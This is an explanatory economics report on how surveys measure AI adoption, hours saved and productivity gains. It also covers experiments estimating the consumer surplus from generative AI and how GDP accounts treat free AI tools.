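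Online panels might still attract people who are unusually comfortable with technology. To test this, the economists compared their figures with a survey by the Pew Research Center, which recruits by postal address and includes people without internet access. Pew found that 27% of adults under 65 had ever used ChatGPT, against 29% who used it in the Bick survey. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the surveys differed in timing and in what they counted. Pew asked at least six months earlier, when fewer people had tried ChatGPT, but it also counted anyone who had tried it once.

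Ipsos, another polling company, also recruits its panel by address, and two recent surveys on that panel show how much wording matters. In June 2026, about three in ten workers said they used AI at work at least weekly, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026). A month later, Epoch AI surveyed 1,103 workers on the same panel, and 469 of them (43% before weighting) had used AI at least partly for work in the past seven days. The Bick survey's 39% falls between the two. If its online recruitment inflates its results, the effect is smaller than the difference between the two wordings.

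### Workers and firms

The Census Bureau surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation, and about 18% reported using AI at the end of 2025, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). The Atlanta Fed's survey of executives found that 78% of the labor force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Allen compares these figures with the 41% of workers in the Bick survey and thinks most of the difference comes from the unit each survey counts.

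A made-up economy with ten firms gives nearly the same three numbers. Nine firms have 5 employees each and one has 155, for 200 workers in total. The large firm and one of the small ones use AI, with 80 people using it themselves at the large firm and 2 at the small one. So 20% of firms use AI, 80% of workers are at firms that use it, and 41% of workers use it themselves.

- Two of ten firms use AI: 20%.
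- Of the 200 workers, 82 use AI: 41%.
- Of the 200 workers, 160 work at a firm that uses AI: 80%.

US employment is similarly concentrated. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees account for 56% of workers, while the 95% with fewer than 50 account for 27%.

Question wording also affects the measured rate of AI use among firms. Until autumn 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". In November it changed this to "any of its business functions", and the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The rate rose by 159% in manufacturing but by 47% in professional services. This makes sense because a law firm that drafts contracts with AI would have counted under the old wording, while a factory that uses it only to draft emails would not.

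In Europe, where a survey lists eight specific AI technologies, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. If the same ratio held in the US, production use in early 2025 would imply that 34% of American firms used AI, twice the share the new question found. The economists conclude that the apparent gap between workers' fast adoption of AI and firms' slow adoption was mostly an illusion. Question wording clearly explains much of the gap, but the new question still found only half the predicted rate. They suggest that a single general question misses firms that a list of technologies would catch.

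Employees are also an unreliable source on whether their company uses AI. Gallup used to ask them whether their organization had implemented AI and allowed only yes or no as an answer, and 44% said yes in May 2025. When it added a "don't know" option, 26% of employees without management duties chose it, compared with 7% of leaders.

### How many hours

Bick, Blandin and Deming also ask on how many days people used generative AI for work in the past week, and for how long on those days. The answers are ranges, so the economists can only calculate a minimum and maximum share of work hours. For example, someone who worked 40 hours over five days might report using AI on several days but not all, for 15 to 60 minutes each day. That person used AI for between 1.3% of the week's hours (two days of 15 minutes) and 10% (four days of an hour).

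*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as revised in October 2025, estimates that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of all US work hours in late 2024, including the hours of workers who don't use it. Earlier versions gave 0.5% to 3.5% and then 1% to 5%.

The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* has the newest figures, which are single estimates. The share of work hours assisted by AI rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share of hours that workers said AI had saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

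Most of the growth in hours of AI use came from new users. The share of workers who used AI in the past week grew by 39%, while hours per weekly user grew by only about 11%. The time saved per hour of use did not grow (it was about 0.39 hours in 2024 and 0.35 in 2026), even though models improved greatly in between. Either most workers were not using the new abilities, or newcomers with less to gain pulled the average down.

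Agents should eventually make this measure unreliable. The survey asks about time spent "actively using" AI, so someone who spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works for eight hours would report ten minutes of use and perhaps a whole day saved. If many people worked this way, the time saved per hour of use would rise steeply. It stayed flat, which suggests that such workers were still rare in mid-2026. This is consistent with the small share of individual ChatGPT users who had opened Codex.

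AI use is also limited within occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a column based on the same survey, reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least 20% of workers use AI. That share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and for less than 3% of job tasks.

### From hours saved to productivity

Since November 2024, the survey has asked AI users how many more hours they would have needed to do the previous week's work without AI. The average user saved 5.4% of their work hours, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4% of hours.

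The economists turn this into a gain in output with a simple model:

*productivity gain = share of work hours that use AI × extra output per hour of use × labor's share of costs*

The economists weight hours by wages, because an hour of a well-paid worker's time adds more to output, and well-paid people use AI more. With these weights, AI assisted 5.7% of hours and saved 1.9%, so each hour of use produced 33% more. They then multiply by labor's share, because people who get more done still have the same machines and buildings. They use 0.57 for that share, a figure from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and get 5.7% × 33% × 0.57 = 1.1%.

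The table changes one assumption at a time. The two bracket rows scale the 5.7% using the survey's lower and upper limits for November 2024, which were 1.3% and 5.4% of all hours.

| Assumption | Hours using AI | Gain per hour | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 5.7% | 33% | 1.1% |
| Gain per hour from experiments | 5.7% | 27% | 0.9% |
| Everyone at the bottom of their time bracket | 2.2% | 33% | 0.4% |
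| Everyone at the top of their time bracket | 9.2% | 33% | 1.7% |
| Workers spend half the saved time resting | 5.7% | 33% | 0.5% |
| AI makes tasks take 19% longer | 5.7% | −16% | −0.5% |

The economists calculated the 33% gain per hour by dividing the reported saving by the estimated hours of use. Multiplying it by those hours therefore only gives back the saving, so the 33% does not independently support the estimate, even though it is close to the 27% average from randomized experiments. The figure also depends on where people fall within their brackets. Without wage weights, the midpoint of 1.3% and 5.4% is 3.35% of hours, and a 1.4% saving then implies a gain of 42% per hour.

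The effect of saved time on output depends on both how much time workers save and how they use it. The economists point out that workers whose employers don't know about the saved time may use it to rest, which makes them better off but adds nothing to output.

Pooled surveys from early 2025 put the time saved at 1.6% of hours and the productivity gain at 1.3%, according to SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. If the same ratio holds for the 2.2% saving reported in mid-2026, the gain since ChatGPT's release is about 1.8%. AI would then have added roughly 0.3 to 0.4 points a year recently, a small part of the 2.1% growth in official output per hour.

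### What people misremember, hide or don't notice

Time saved is the weakest part of the survey, because nobody observes the week they would have had without AI. *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (Rinehart, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks. AI made the tasks take 19% longer, but the developers thought it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and its tools are long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how AI affects programmers now. It is still good evidence that people can be wrong about even the direction of the effect.

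Reported time savings also vary too much between surveys to be reliable. *Most workers use unapproved AI tools at work, research reveals* (Workplace Journal, 2025) reports that users of AI assistants in a Microsoft survey in Britain said they saved 7.75 hours a week on administration, 3.5 times as much as American users reported. The article also gives a national total of 12.1 billion hours a year. This total seems to assume that every worker saves as much as a typical user, since about 34 million people have jobs in Britain and that many people saving 7.75 hours a week would reach it in 46 working weeks. Microsoft sells AI assistants, so it benefits from high estimates.

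Some workers hide their use of AI. ITPro's *Workers are using generative AI tools on the sly* describes a 2024 Deloitte survey in Britain that asked users about other people's use, which is easier to answer honestly than a question about their own. Of those users, 17% thought "a great deal" of employees used generative AI without their employer's explicit approval, and 45% thought "a fair amount" did. Workers are probably more honest with an outside survey than with their employer, but concealment should still lower the number who report using AI.

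Some people may now overreport their AI use. Allen suggests that executives feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency, and Hartley and colleagues note that companies have begun to consider AI use in performance reviews. If workers have gone from hiding their use to exaggerating it, surveys will overstate growth even when each year's error is small.

People may also use AI without realizing it. In a March 2026 poll, 61% of people who used Microsoft Copilot encountered it inside programs such as Word, Excel or Teams, and 47% of Gemini users saw it in search summaries, according to Ipsos. WCBM's *AI use on the job rising, but fast adoption faces speed bumps* reports that Anton Dahbura, an AI expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks Gallup undercounts AI use at work for this reason. The undercount should grow as more AI is built into ordinary software.

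### Who pays for AI at work

In the March poll, people who used AI for work also reported who provided it. A third used a service from their employer, 11% used both an employer's service and their own, and half relied on a personal subscription or a free account, according to the full results from Ipsos (2026). A count of employers' licences would therefore miss more than half of the people who use AI for work.

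The question did not separate people who pay from people on free plans. Epoch AI's July survey did, and it sorted the answers into five occupational groups. Each group has only 49 to 207 respondents, and a result of 50% in the smallest could be off by 12 points or more. The breakdown can therefore show large differences between groups but cannot rank groups with similar results.

Deloitte found in 2024 that 31% of British employees who used generative AI for work paid for tools themselves, according to HR magazine's *A third of employees pay for their own AI tools*. Deloitte Ireland's *Nearly two-thirds (65%) of employees use free external GenAI in work* (2026) reports that 65% in Ireland used free tools or paid for their own, and 35% had an employer who paid. In the Microsoft survey, 41% said one reason they used unapproved AI at work was that they liked the tools they already used at home,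 and 28% said their company offered no approved option.

Consumer payments include a good deal of business demand. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* finds that 58% of employed people who pay for their own subscription use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks. If that means at least half their use is for work, and all subscribers pay the same, then at least 29% of employed subscribers' spending is for work. The true share is higher, because some of the 58% use AI mostly for work, and the other 42% probably use it for work sometimes.

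Business payments also cover some personal use, though it is harder to measure. Among people with a plan from their employer, 76% use AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, so up to 24% use it mostly for personal tasks. Some of them may do those tasks on a private account, in which case their employer pays only for the work use.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American AI users. In it, 79% of ChatGPT's paying users paid for their own plans, while 28% of Copilot's did and the rest had a plan from work or school. Card data therefore cover ChatGPT's paid use much better than Copilot's.

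## Experiments that ask what people would accept to give up AI

Surveys of AI use count people equally whether they would be lost without a chatbot or would barely miss it. To measure how much people value AI, economists offer them money to stop using it for a month and record who refuses. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate from such answers that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American users in early 2026, beyond what they paid for it. The estimate comes from a short calculation and depends far more on some steps than on others.

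### One offer, one answer

The economists surveyed 1,491 AI users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in return for a stated sum. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Nobody received the money or lost access.

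One answer says little about one person. Someone who refuses $20 values AI at more than $20 a month, but it could be $21 or $2,000. Across many people, though, the share who refuse each sum traces out a demand curve. The economists fit a smooth curve, called a logit, to the answers:

*share who accept an offer of p dollars = Λ(α + β ln p)*

The function Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the share of people who would quit for $1, and the slope β sets how fast that share rises with the offer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, raising it from $10 to $20 has the same effect inside the brackets as raising it from $100 to $200.

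Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't print α and β, but their median and mean for 2026 imply that α is about −1.00 and β about 0.41. Their appendix also reports that acceptance rises by an average of 0.087 for each unit of ln p, which implies nearly the same β, about 0.42. At an offer of $20, α + β ln p is −1.00 + 0.41 × 3.00 = 0.23, and Λ(0.23) is 0.56, so 56% of users would accept and 44% would refuse.

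| Offer for one month | $1 | $10 | $20 | $50 | $100 | $200 | $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who refuse (fitted curve, 2026) | 73% | 51% | 44% | 35% | 29% | 24% | 18% |

The median is the offer that half of users accept, which is e^(1.00/0.41), or about $11.50. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals. The economists stop measuring that area at $500, their highest offer, so someone who would hold out for $5,000 counts as $500. This gives a mean of $124.50 a month. To get a national total, they multiply by the number of users and by 12 months:

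- 2025: $98.00 × 98.78 million users × 12 = $116.2 billion
- 2026: $124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 = $172.3 billion

The user counts come from the Bick survey, which covers ages 18 to 64, so the total leaves out everyone over 64. Older respondents, however, tended to ask for more money to give up AI.

### Who holds out for more

How often people use AI predicts their answers best. Regular users' median value for AI was $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users', after controlling for everything else the economists measured. People who used AI at work were 5.8 percentage points less likely to accept a given offer. In the same regression, raising the natural log of the offer by one unit increased acceptance by 8.4 points, so someone who uses AI at work is about as likely to accept $100 as a similar person who doesn't is to accept $50 (5.8/8.4 ≈ ln 2).

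Income and education made no significant difference once the economists took usage into account. Which chatbot people used, and how many, didn't matter either. This fits the evidence from card records that consumers treat the main providers as substitutes.

The median amount subscribers would accept to give up AI was only $2.90 higher than for similar non-subscribers. The gap may be small partly because subscribers would also save the fee. Someone who gets $45 of value from a $20 subscription should ask for only $25 to give it up. The economists therefore treat the answers as surplus and don't subtract the fee. Some respondents may not have reasoned this way, especially those who had just paid for the month.

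### Splitting the growth

Between the two surveys, the total grew by $56 billion, or 48%. The economists' online tracker splits such changes into three parts: the rise in average value times the old number of users, the rise in users times the old average value, and the remainder, which it attributes to the two rising together.

| Source of growth, July 2025 to March 2026 | Calculation | Amount |
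|---|---|---|
| Higher valuations | 98.78 million × $26.50 × 12 | $31.4 billion |
| More users | $98.00 × 16.55 million × 12 | $19.5 billion |
| Interaction | 16.55 million × $26.50 × 12 | $5.3 billion |
| **Total** | | **$56.1 billion** |

More than half of the earlier growth came from higher valuations, but a third wave in July 2026 reversed the pattern. In the tracker, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the total at $183 billion, up 58% from a year earlier. The average value per user had slipped slightly since March, so all the growth since then came from new users. The average was about $120 if the users are the 61.8% of adults under 65 whom the Bick survey found using AI in the second quarter.

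The drop from $124.50 to $120 is too small to interpret. Each offer in the March survey went to about 270 people, and with groups that size, chance alone could move the mean by roughly $12 in either direction. The $26.50 rise in the year before is harder to attribute to chance. Neither change closely matches improvements in the models, which got better in both periods.

### The $500 cap

The choice of cap affects the total more than anything else in the calculation. On the fitted curve, only about a fifth of the people who refused $500 would accept $1,000. When each doubling of the offer persuades fewer than half of the remaining refusers, it adds more to the area under the curve than the doubling before, so the area grows without limit. This happens whenever the slope, β, is below 1. Here β is 0.41, so the mean is infinite without a cap.

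The table recalculates the totals with different caps, using the slopes implied by the published means and medians (about 0.36 for 2025 and 0.41 for 2026).

| Highest value counted | 2025 total | 2026 total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $60 billion | $89 billion | 50% |
| $500 (as published) | $116 billion | $172 billion | 48% |
| $1,000 | $190 billion | $279 billion | 47% |

The level triples from the first row to the last, but the growth rate hardly changes, so the trend is much more useful than the total. The economists similarly say that biases common to all the surveys matter less for changes over time than for levels.

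They call their cap conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500, and a higher cap could indeed only raise the total. But if 12% of users count as $500 each, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 mean, almost half. Only about a seventh of the sample received the $500 offer, so that $60 rests on the answers of about 33 people. Some of them may earn their living with AI and have meant their answer. Others may have refused because they didn't believe the offer or had stopped reading carefully.

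### Which users, which survey, which median

The 2025 total combines a July survey with the 48% usage rate that the Bick survey found in February. By August, the Bick survey had found a rate of 55%. Using the August rate gives 113 million users in the summer of 2025 and a total of $133 billion, and it lowers the total's growth to March 2026 from 48% to 29%. Almost all of the remaining growth comes from higher valuations.

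The March 2026 total should also be corrected upward, because it uses a rate from November 2025. If use had risen from 56% in November to about 60% by March, on its way to 62% in the second quarter, the total would be $185 billion and growth would return to 39%. Surplus would then have hardly changed between March and July 2026. A fair estimate of growth from mid-2025 to early 2026 is 30% to 40%.

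The starting value of $98 is also uncertain. Avinash Collis, one of the five economists, gives the same mean in slides for a survey from the end of 2024 (Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, also lists the share of users who refused each offer). A Wall Street Journal article by Collis and Brynjolfsson, which Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* quotes, likewise puts the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. In that survey the offers ran from $1 to $400:

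| Offer | $1 | $3 | $7 | $20 | $55 | $150 | $400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who refused | 55.9% | 50.6% | 46.5% | 42.1% | 28.4% | 27.5% | 12.2% |

Joining these points with straight lines and measuring the area beneath them up to $400 gives $98.06. The $98 mean therefore appears to cover the curve only up to $400, not $500. This may be the same survey that the 2026 paper dates to July 2025, since the median in the table also falls a little above $3. If so, extending the curve to $500 would add about $11 to the starting mean, and the rise in average value would shrink from 27% to about 14%. But two different surveys could have produced the same mean by chance.

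The paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in its table of results and $2.27 in parts of the text, so the 2026 median of about $11.40 is either 3.4 or five times the earlier one. Medians from the same research group vary even more widely. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson 2025) reports preliminary results from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025, in which the median value of access to ChatGPT alone was $25 a month. People should require no more money to give up ChatGPT than to give up every AI tool, because they could switch to Gemini. Yet $25 is about seven times the $3.39 median for all AI tools in July 2025. Because the medians vary so much, we can conclude little from them except that the typical user's valuation is modest.

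### Surplus and revenue

To show that users keep most of the gains, the economists compare $172 billion of American surplus with $14.2 billion of revenue, which they describe as the global consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. The revenue figure comes from a July 2025 press release by the research firm Gartner. It is a forecast of what end users worldwide would spend on generative AI models that year, not a sum of reported sales, and Gartner's "end users" are final buyers of any kind, including businesses.

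Better revenue data would not reverse the conclusion. OpenAI's consumer sales were running at about $20 billion a year worldwide by the third quarter of 2026. The result depends much more on how one averages the surplus. If every user had the median value of $11.48, the 2026 total would be only $15.9 billion, about the same as the Gartner forecast. The estimated surplus is so much larger than revenue because a minority of users say they would refuse hundreds of dollars to give up AI.

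Collis calculates from the 2024 figures that consumers received 93% of the welfare gains, dividing their $97 billion by the sum of that amount and $7 billion of US revenue. He and the paper both compare this with William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators captured about 3% of the social returns from major twentieth-century technologies. However, Nordhaus measured innovators' profits, while the $7 billion is revenue, out of which AI companies must also pay for chips, electricity and staff. Companies that make losses capture less than their revenue suggests.

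### Why people who refuse $20 don't pay $20

More than two in five AI users would refuse $20 to go without AI for a month. They make up about a quarter of all adults under 65, but only about 3% of consumers pay for a subscription, and most subscriptions cost around $20. It may look as though most of the people who refused were exaggerating.

A person can consistently refuse $20 to give up AI for a month and decline to pay $20 for a month's subscription. The survey asks people to give up all AI, including the free versions, while a subscription adds only the difference between the free version and the paid one. Suppose a user gets $60 of value a month from a free chatbot and would get $72 from the paid version. She refuses $20 to stop using AI because she would lose $60 of value. She also declines to subscribe because she would pay $20 for an extra $12 of value. If every company closed its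 free tier, she would subscribe, because $20 would then get her $72 of value.

In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms*, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla (2026) report that paying subscribers get the newest model, faster answers, exclusive features and fewer limits. In four experiments with 1,063 people, they offered users hypothetical plans that included an unrestricted version with advertising. Free users preferred it to their limited plan, so they wanted the better product and were willing to accept advertisements for it, but not to pay the full fee. When there was only one plan with advertising, some paying subscribers also wanted to move down to it.

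Even a model that people clearly prefer may be worth little more to them. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people in 52 countries talk to four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which, then bid for a weekly subscription to each. People picked the first answer from a version tuned to their own past preferences as the best 32% of the time, against 22% for the standard model, but bid only $0.43 a week more for the tuned version, or less than $2 a month. The models were small and the bids hypothetical, so the amount itself means little, but it shows that people can notice an improvement and still value it at far less than a $20 monthly fee.

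This limits what such surveys can show about the spread of capability, because the answers measure the total value of access to AI, including abilities that are years old. The latest abilities are mostly in paid versions, which few people buy.

### Bids with real money behind them

People may answer carelessly when their answers have no consequences, so economists often use a method that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964. Each participant names the smallest payment they would accept to give up a product, and a computer then draws a random price. If the price is at least that amount, the participant receives the price drawn and must give up the product. Otherwise they keep the product and receive no payment.

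Participants do best by stating their true value because the number they give determines only whether a deal happens, not how much they receive. Suppose a month of Facebook is worth $50 to someone who asks for $80. If the computer draws $70, he misses a deal that would have left him $20 better off. If he instead asks for $30 and the computer draws $40, he has to give up Facebook for the month for $10 less than it is worth to him.

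In the best-known experiment of this kind, Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median participant asked for about $100 and the mean was about $180. Other studies with real stakes have found lower figures:

| Study | What people gave up | Value |
|---|---|---|
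| Allcott and colleagues | Facebook, four weeks, 2018 | Median about $100 |
| Brynjolfsson's *GDP-B* slides | Facebook, one month, United States | Median $38 |
| Brynjolfsson's *GDP-B* slides | Facebook, one month, 13 countries | Median $31 |

Part of the gap arises because Allcott and colleagues recruited people who spent more than 15 minutes a day on Facebook. Real money makes people answer more carefully, but studies that use it still produce different estimates.

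Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, proposed such experiments as a way to measure the surplus from digital goods. Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, surveyed nearly 20,000 users and found average values of $78 a month for X, $87 for LinkedIn, $91 for Instagram and $101 for Facebook. In their second wave, they held one respondent in a hundred to their answers. They also varied the highest price on the list between $100, $150 and $200, in case people took the list as a hint about what answer was reasonable. Because those lists stopped at $200 or less, the closest comparison for AI is the mean with a $200 cap, about $65 a month in 2026. On that basis, AI chatbots were worth somewhat less per user than any of the four platforms.

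Nobody has run a real-stakes version of the national AI survey. Several recent experiments have used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method on AI, but some did not use real stakes. Participants in *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026) could bid up to $15 from a bonus for the text model they preferred, but the researchers did not carry out the payments. Kirk and colleagues also describe the bids in their experiment as hypothetical.

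*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest example of an experiment with real bids. Its 577 participants first watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, with one, three or five failures. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves, with a $0.50 reward if the diagram came out right. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, that chance was worth $0.45, $0.35 or $0.25. The average bids were $0.27, $0.24 and $0.21, so they fell by only $0.06 while the value of the chance fell by $0.20. The experiment can't show what a chatbot is worth in daily life, because the researchers set the reward. But it suggests that people adjust slowly when they learn how good a tool is, and valuations that lag behind quality would be a poor early signal of capability.

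### Do hypothetical questions overstate the value?

Studies of other goods have often found that people claim to value things more when no real money is involved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this is a concern for their AI survey, but they say that answers were anonymous and that any bias probably affects every wave, so it would distort the trend less than the level.

Collis's stronger reply is that when his team asked people about giving up Facebook, the values were 3.5 times as high with real stakes as with hypothetical ones. A plausible reason is that people lose nothing by agreeing to an imaginary month without Facebook, so they accept offers they would turn down if their account were really going to be locked. If AI users answer the same way, $172 billion is too low.

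A recent experiment gives some evidence that people are less willing to give up AI when the request is real than when it is hypothetical. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. They screened 7,900 people, and 2,895 said they would accept $40 a week. If everyone answered that question, 37% were willing to stop for two weeks for $80. The fitted curve from the national survey predicts that 69% would accept $80 for a month. However, the two groups differ, and some people may have refused because the study also involved many surveys and a browser extension that blocked AI websites.

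Open-ended questions about products that don't yet exist can instead overstate their value. In *LifeVal*, an OpenAI paper, Yang, Proehl and colleagues (2026) asked 3,837 Americans the most they would have paid over 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with various activities, such as moving house or finding childcare. Each person priced 30 of the 148 activities. The total for all 148 is $1.7 trillion a year, or more than $500 a month for every adult in the country. People who price one activity at a time don't have to consider whether they could afford all 148. OpenAI uses the answers mainly to choose tasks for a benchmark, which requires only relative values, and its researchers warn that the amounts depend on how people imagine the assistant.

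### Compensation or payment

LifeVal asked what people would pay, while the national survey asks what they would accept, and people usually give much higher answers to the second question. A review of such studies by John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, found that the gap is larger for goods less like those people ordinarily buy. Chatbots may be such a good, since most people have never bought a subscription.

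The economists reply that because respondents already have access, compensation is the right measure of what they would lose. It would also be the right measure for a government considering a ban on chatbots, but not for a company setting prices.

The one-month period may make the estimate too low or too high. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think people would want more than 12 times as much to give up AI for a year as for a month, because they can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year. But someone who gave up AI for a year would also have time to find other tools, or to relearn how to do the work without them.

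### Habit

People may refuse to give up a product mainly because they are used to it. Allcott and colleagues found signs of this with Facebook. People they had paid to deactivate their accounts used it much less for weeks after the experiment ended, and asked for less money to give it up again. The researchers concluded that ordinary measures may overstate the consumer surplus from Facebook.

Zhao and colleagues found something similar, though weaker, for AI. Two weeks after the experiment, people who had abstained for 14 days reported spending less time on AI than a comparison group that had abstained for one day. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, use did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers didn't ask again how much money people would want to give up AI, so it is unknown whether two weeks without it lowers its value to users. About a fifth of the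 people who finished the two-week programme had broken their agreement to abstain, even though an $80 bonus depended on keeping it. They may have underestimated how useful AI was to them, or how strong the habit was.

Brynjolfsson's slides cite research by Allcott, Gentzkow and Lena Song that attributes 31% of social media use to a lack of self-control, and note that his measure does not yet include the costs of such use. The slides also present contrary evidence from the 13-country Facebook study, in which about 400 people accepted money to deactivate their accounts for a month. Two years later, 92.7% of them were active on Facebook, compared with 92.9% of everyone else. If they had found they were better off without it, more of them should have stayed away, though a strong enough habit would also have brought them back.

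### Products that people wish did not exist

People may also want compensation for giving up a product because everyone around them has it. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,000 American college students that separates this reason from others. With real money at stake, students wanted an average of $55 to deactivate TikTok for four weeks on their own, and $47 to deactivate Instagram. But when asked about deactivating the platform for every participant at their university, the average user was willing to pay $24 to be rid of TikTok and $6 to be rid of Instagram.

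So a student can value TikTok at $55 as long as others use it, and still wish it didn't exist. Among users who felt this way, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out. Non-users would have paid even more to remove the platforms. As a check, the researchers ran the same tests on a maps app, and only 5% of respondents said they would prefer a world without it. In the academic version of the study, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that standard measures of surplus fail when a product affects people who don't use it, because those measures, like the AI survey, take everyone else's use as given.

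AI could resemble maps for some purposes and TikTok for others. A cook who asks a chatbot for a recipe is unaffected by whether other cooks use one. But suppose 100 people apply for ten jobs, and each uses a chatbot to polish a cover letter. Anyone who stopped alone would be at a disadvantage and might ask for $50 to do it, which adds up to $5,000 of measured surplus across all 100. If they all stopped together, the same number would get jobs, and as a group they would lose only the time the chatbot saved them.

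Using AI may also make people slightly lonelier, and users' answers may not account for this. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI for two weeks met more people in person and became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to a chatbot. A user who doesn't notice this effect won't lower the sum she asks for to give up AI, and her answer also leaves out the loss to people who would have enjoyed her questions.

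Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they have not done a full welfare analysis and that they leave out effects on others, good or bad, including any on the pace of scientific discovery. Bursztyn and colleagues asked students how much they would pay, or want to receive, to give up a product if everyone around them gave it up too. Nobody has yet asked AI users this question.

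## How national accounts treat free digital goods

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated in July 2026 that Americans gain $183 billion a year from AI, a benefit that GDP leaves out. GDP does include much of what companies spend to build AI and a small part of what people pay for it. GDP is meant to measure production, not how well off people are, so the omission is not necessarily a mistake. But a forecaster needs to know which benefits of AI can appear in GDP and productivity statistics and which never will.

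### One chatbot in the accounts

Statisticians calculate GDP by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports. Suppose a small American chatbot company has 1,000 free users and makes the following transactions in one month.

| Transaction | Amount | How statisticians record it | Direct effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people use the free version | $0 | Not recorded | $0 |
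| 50 households pay $20 each | $1,000 | Consumption | +$1,000 |
| An accounting firm buys licences | $600 | Input to tax returns | $0 |
| A car maker buys advertising | $500 | Input to cars | $0 |
| The company builds a data center | $10,000 | Investment | +$10,000 |
| The data center's chips come from abroad | $6,000 | Imports | −$6,000 |
| **Total** | | | **+$5,000** |

The company earned $2,100 from customers, but only the $1,000 from households adds to GDP directly. The data center adds $4,000, which is the $10,000 of investment minus $6,000 of imported chips. Statisticians subtract the chips because another country produced them, not because imports make the country poorer. The same pattern appears in actual GDP. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), James Hamilton writes that AI investment made a big contribution to growth, but that its net contribution was more modest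 because much of the spending went on imported goods.

If a subscriber lives in London, her $20 payment counts as an American export. British statisticians record it as consumption and then subtract it as an import, so most of the £1 billion a year that Britons spend on AI subscriptions probably adds little to British GDP.

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates American GDP, gives an example of an employer's licence in Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. In its example, a software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells a custom program for $100. GDP rises by $100, of which $25 comes from the AI provider and $75 from the software company. If the code generator lets the company write the program with fewer staff, the gain becomes part of its profit and can't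 be distinguished from other profit. The three-month term matters because software that a firm uses for more than a year usually counts as investment and adds to GDP directly.

Companies also build AI for themselves. In another of the BEA economists' examples, a telecommunications company does $50 worth of research and uses it to write $50 worth of customer service software. GDP rises by $100, although nobody bought anything. By the same rule, if a chatbot company spends $1 million on engineers to develop a model it gives away, GDP rises by about $1 million, whether or not anyone uses the model.

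In the public sector, AI can reduce measured output even when the service stays the same. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that statisticians often value public services at the cost of providing them. Suppose a city spends $100,000 a year on staff to answer residents' letters, then answers the same letters with a $30,000 AI licence. Measured output falls by $70,000, though the city could spend the savings on something else.

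### When a free tool replaces a paid tutor

A family pays a tutor $200 a month for lessons it values at $260. It then switches to a free chatbot, whose lessons it values at only $180 because the chatbot teaches less well. The tutor fills the same hours with other work that pays $150 a month.

| | With the tutor | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the lessons to the family | $260 | $180 |
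| What the family pays | $200 | $0 |
| Family's surplus | $60 | $180 |
| Tutor's earnings from other work | $0 | $150 |
| **GDP** | **$200** | **$150** |

GDP falls by $50. If the tutor works five hours a month, measured output per hour falls from $40 to $30. Yet the value people get rises from $260 to at least $330, with $180 from the chatbot and at least $150 from the tutor's new work. Coyle and Poquiz report that the economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura call this "output-saving technical change".

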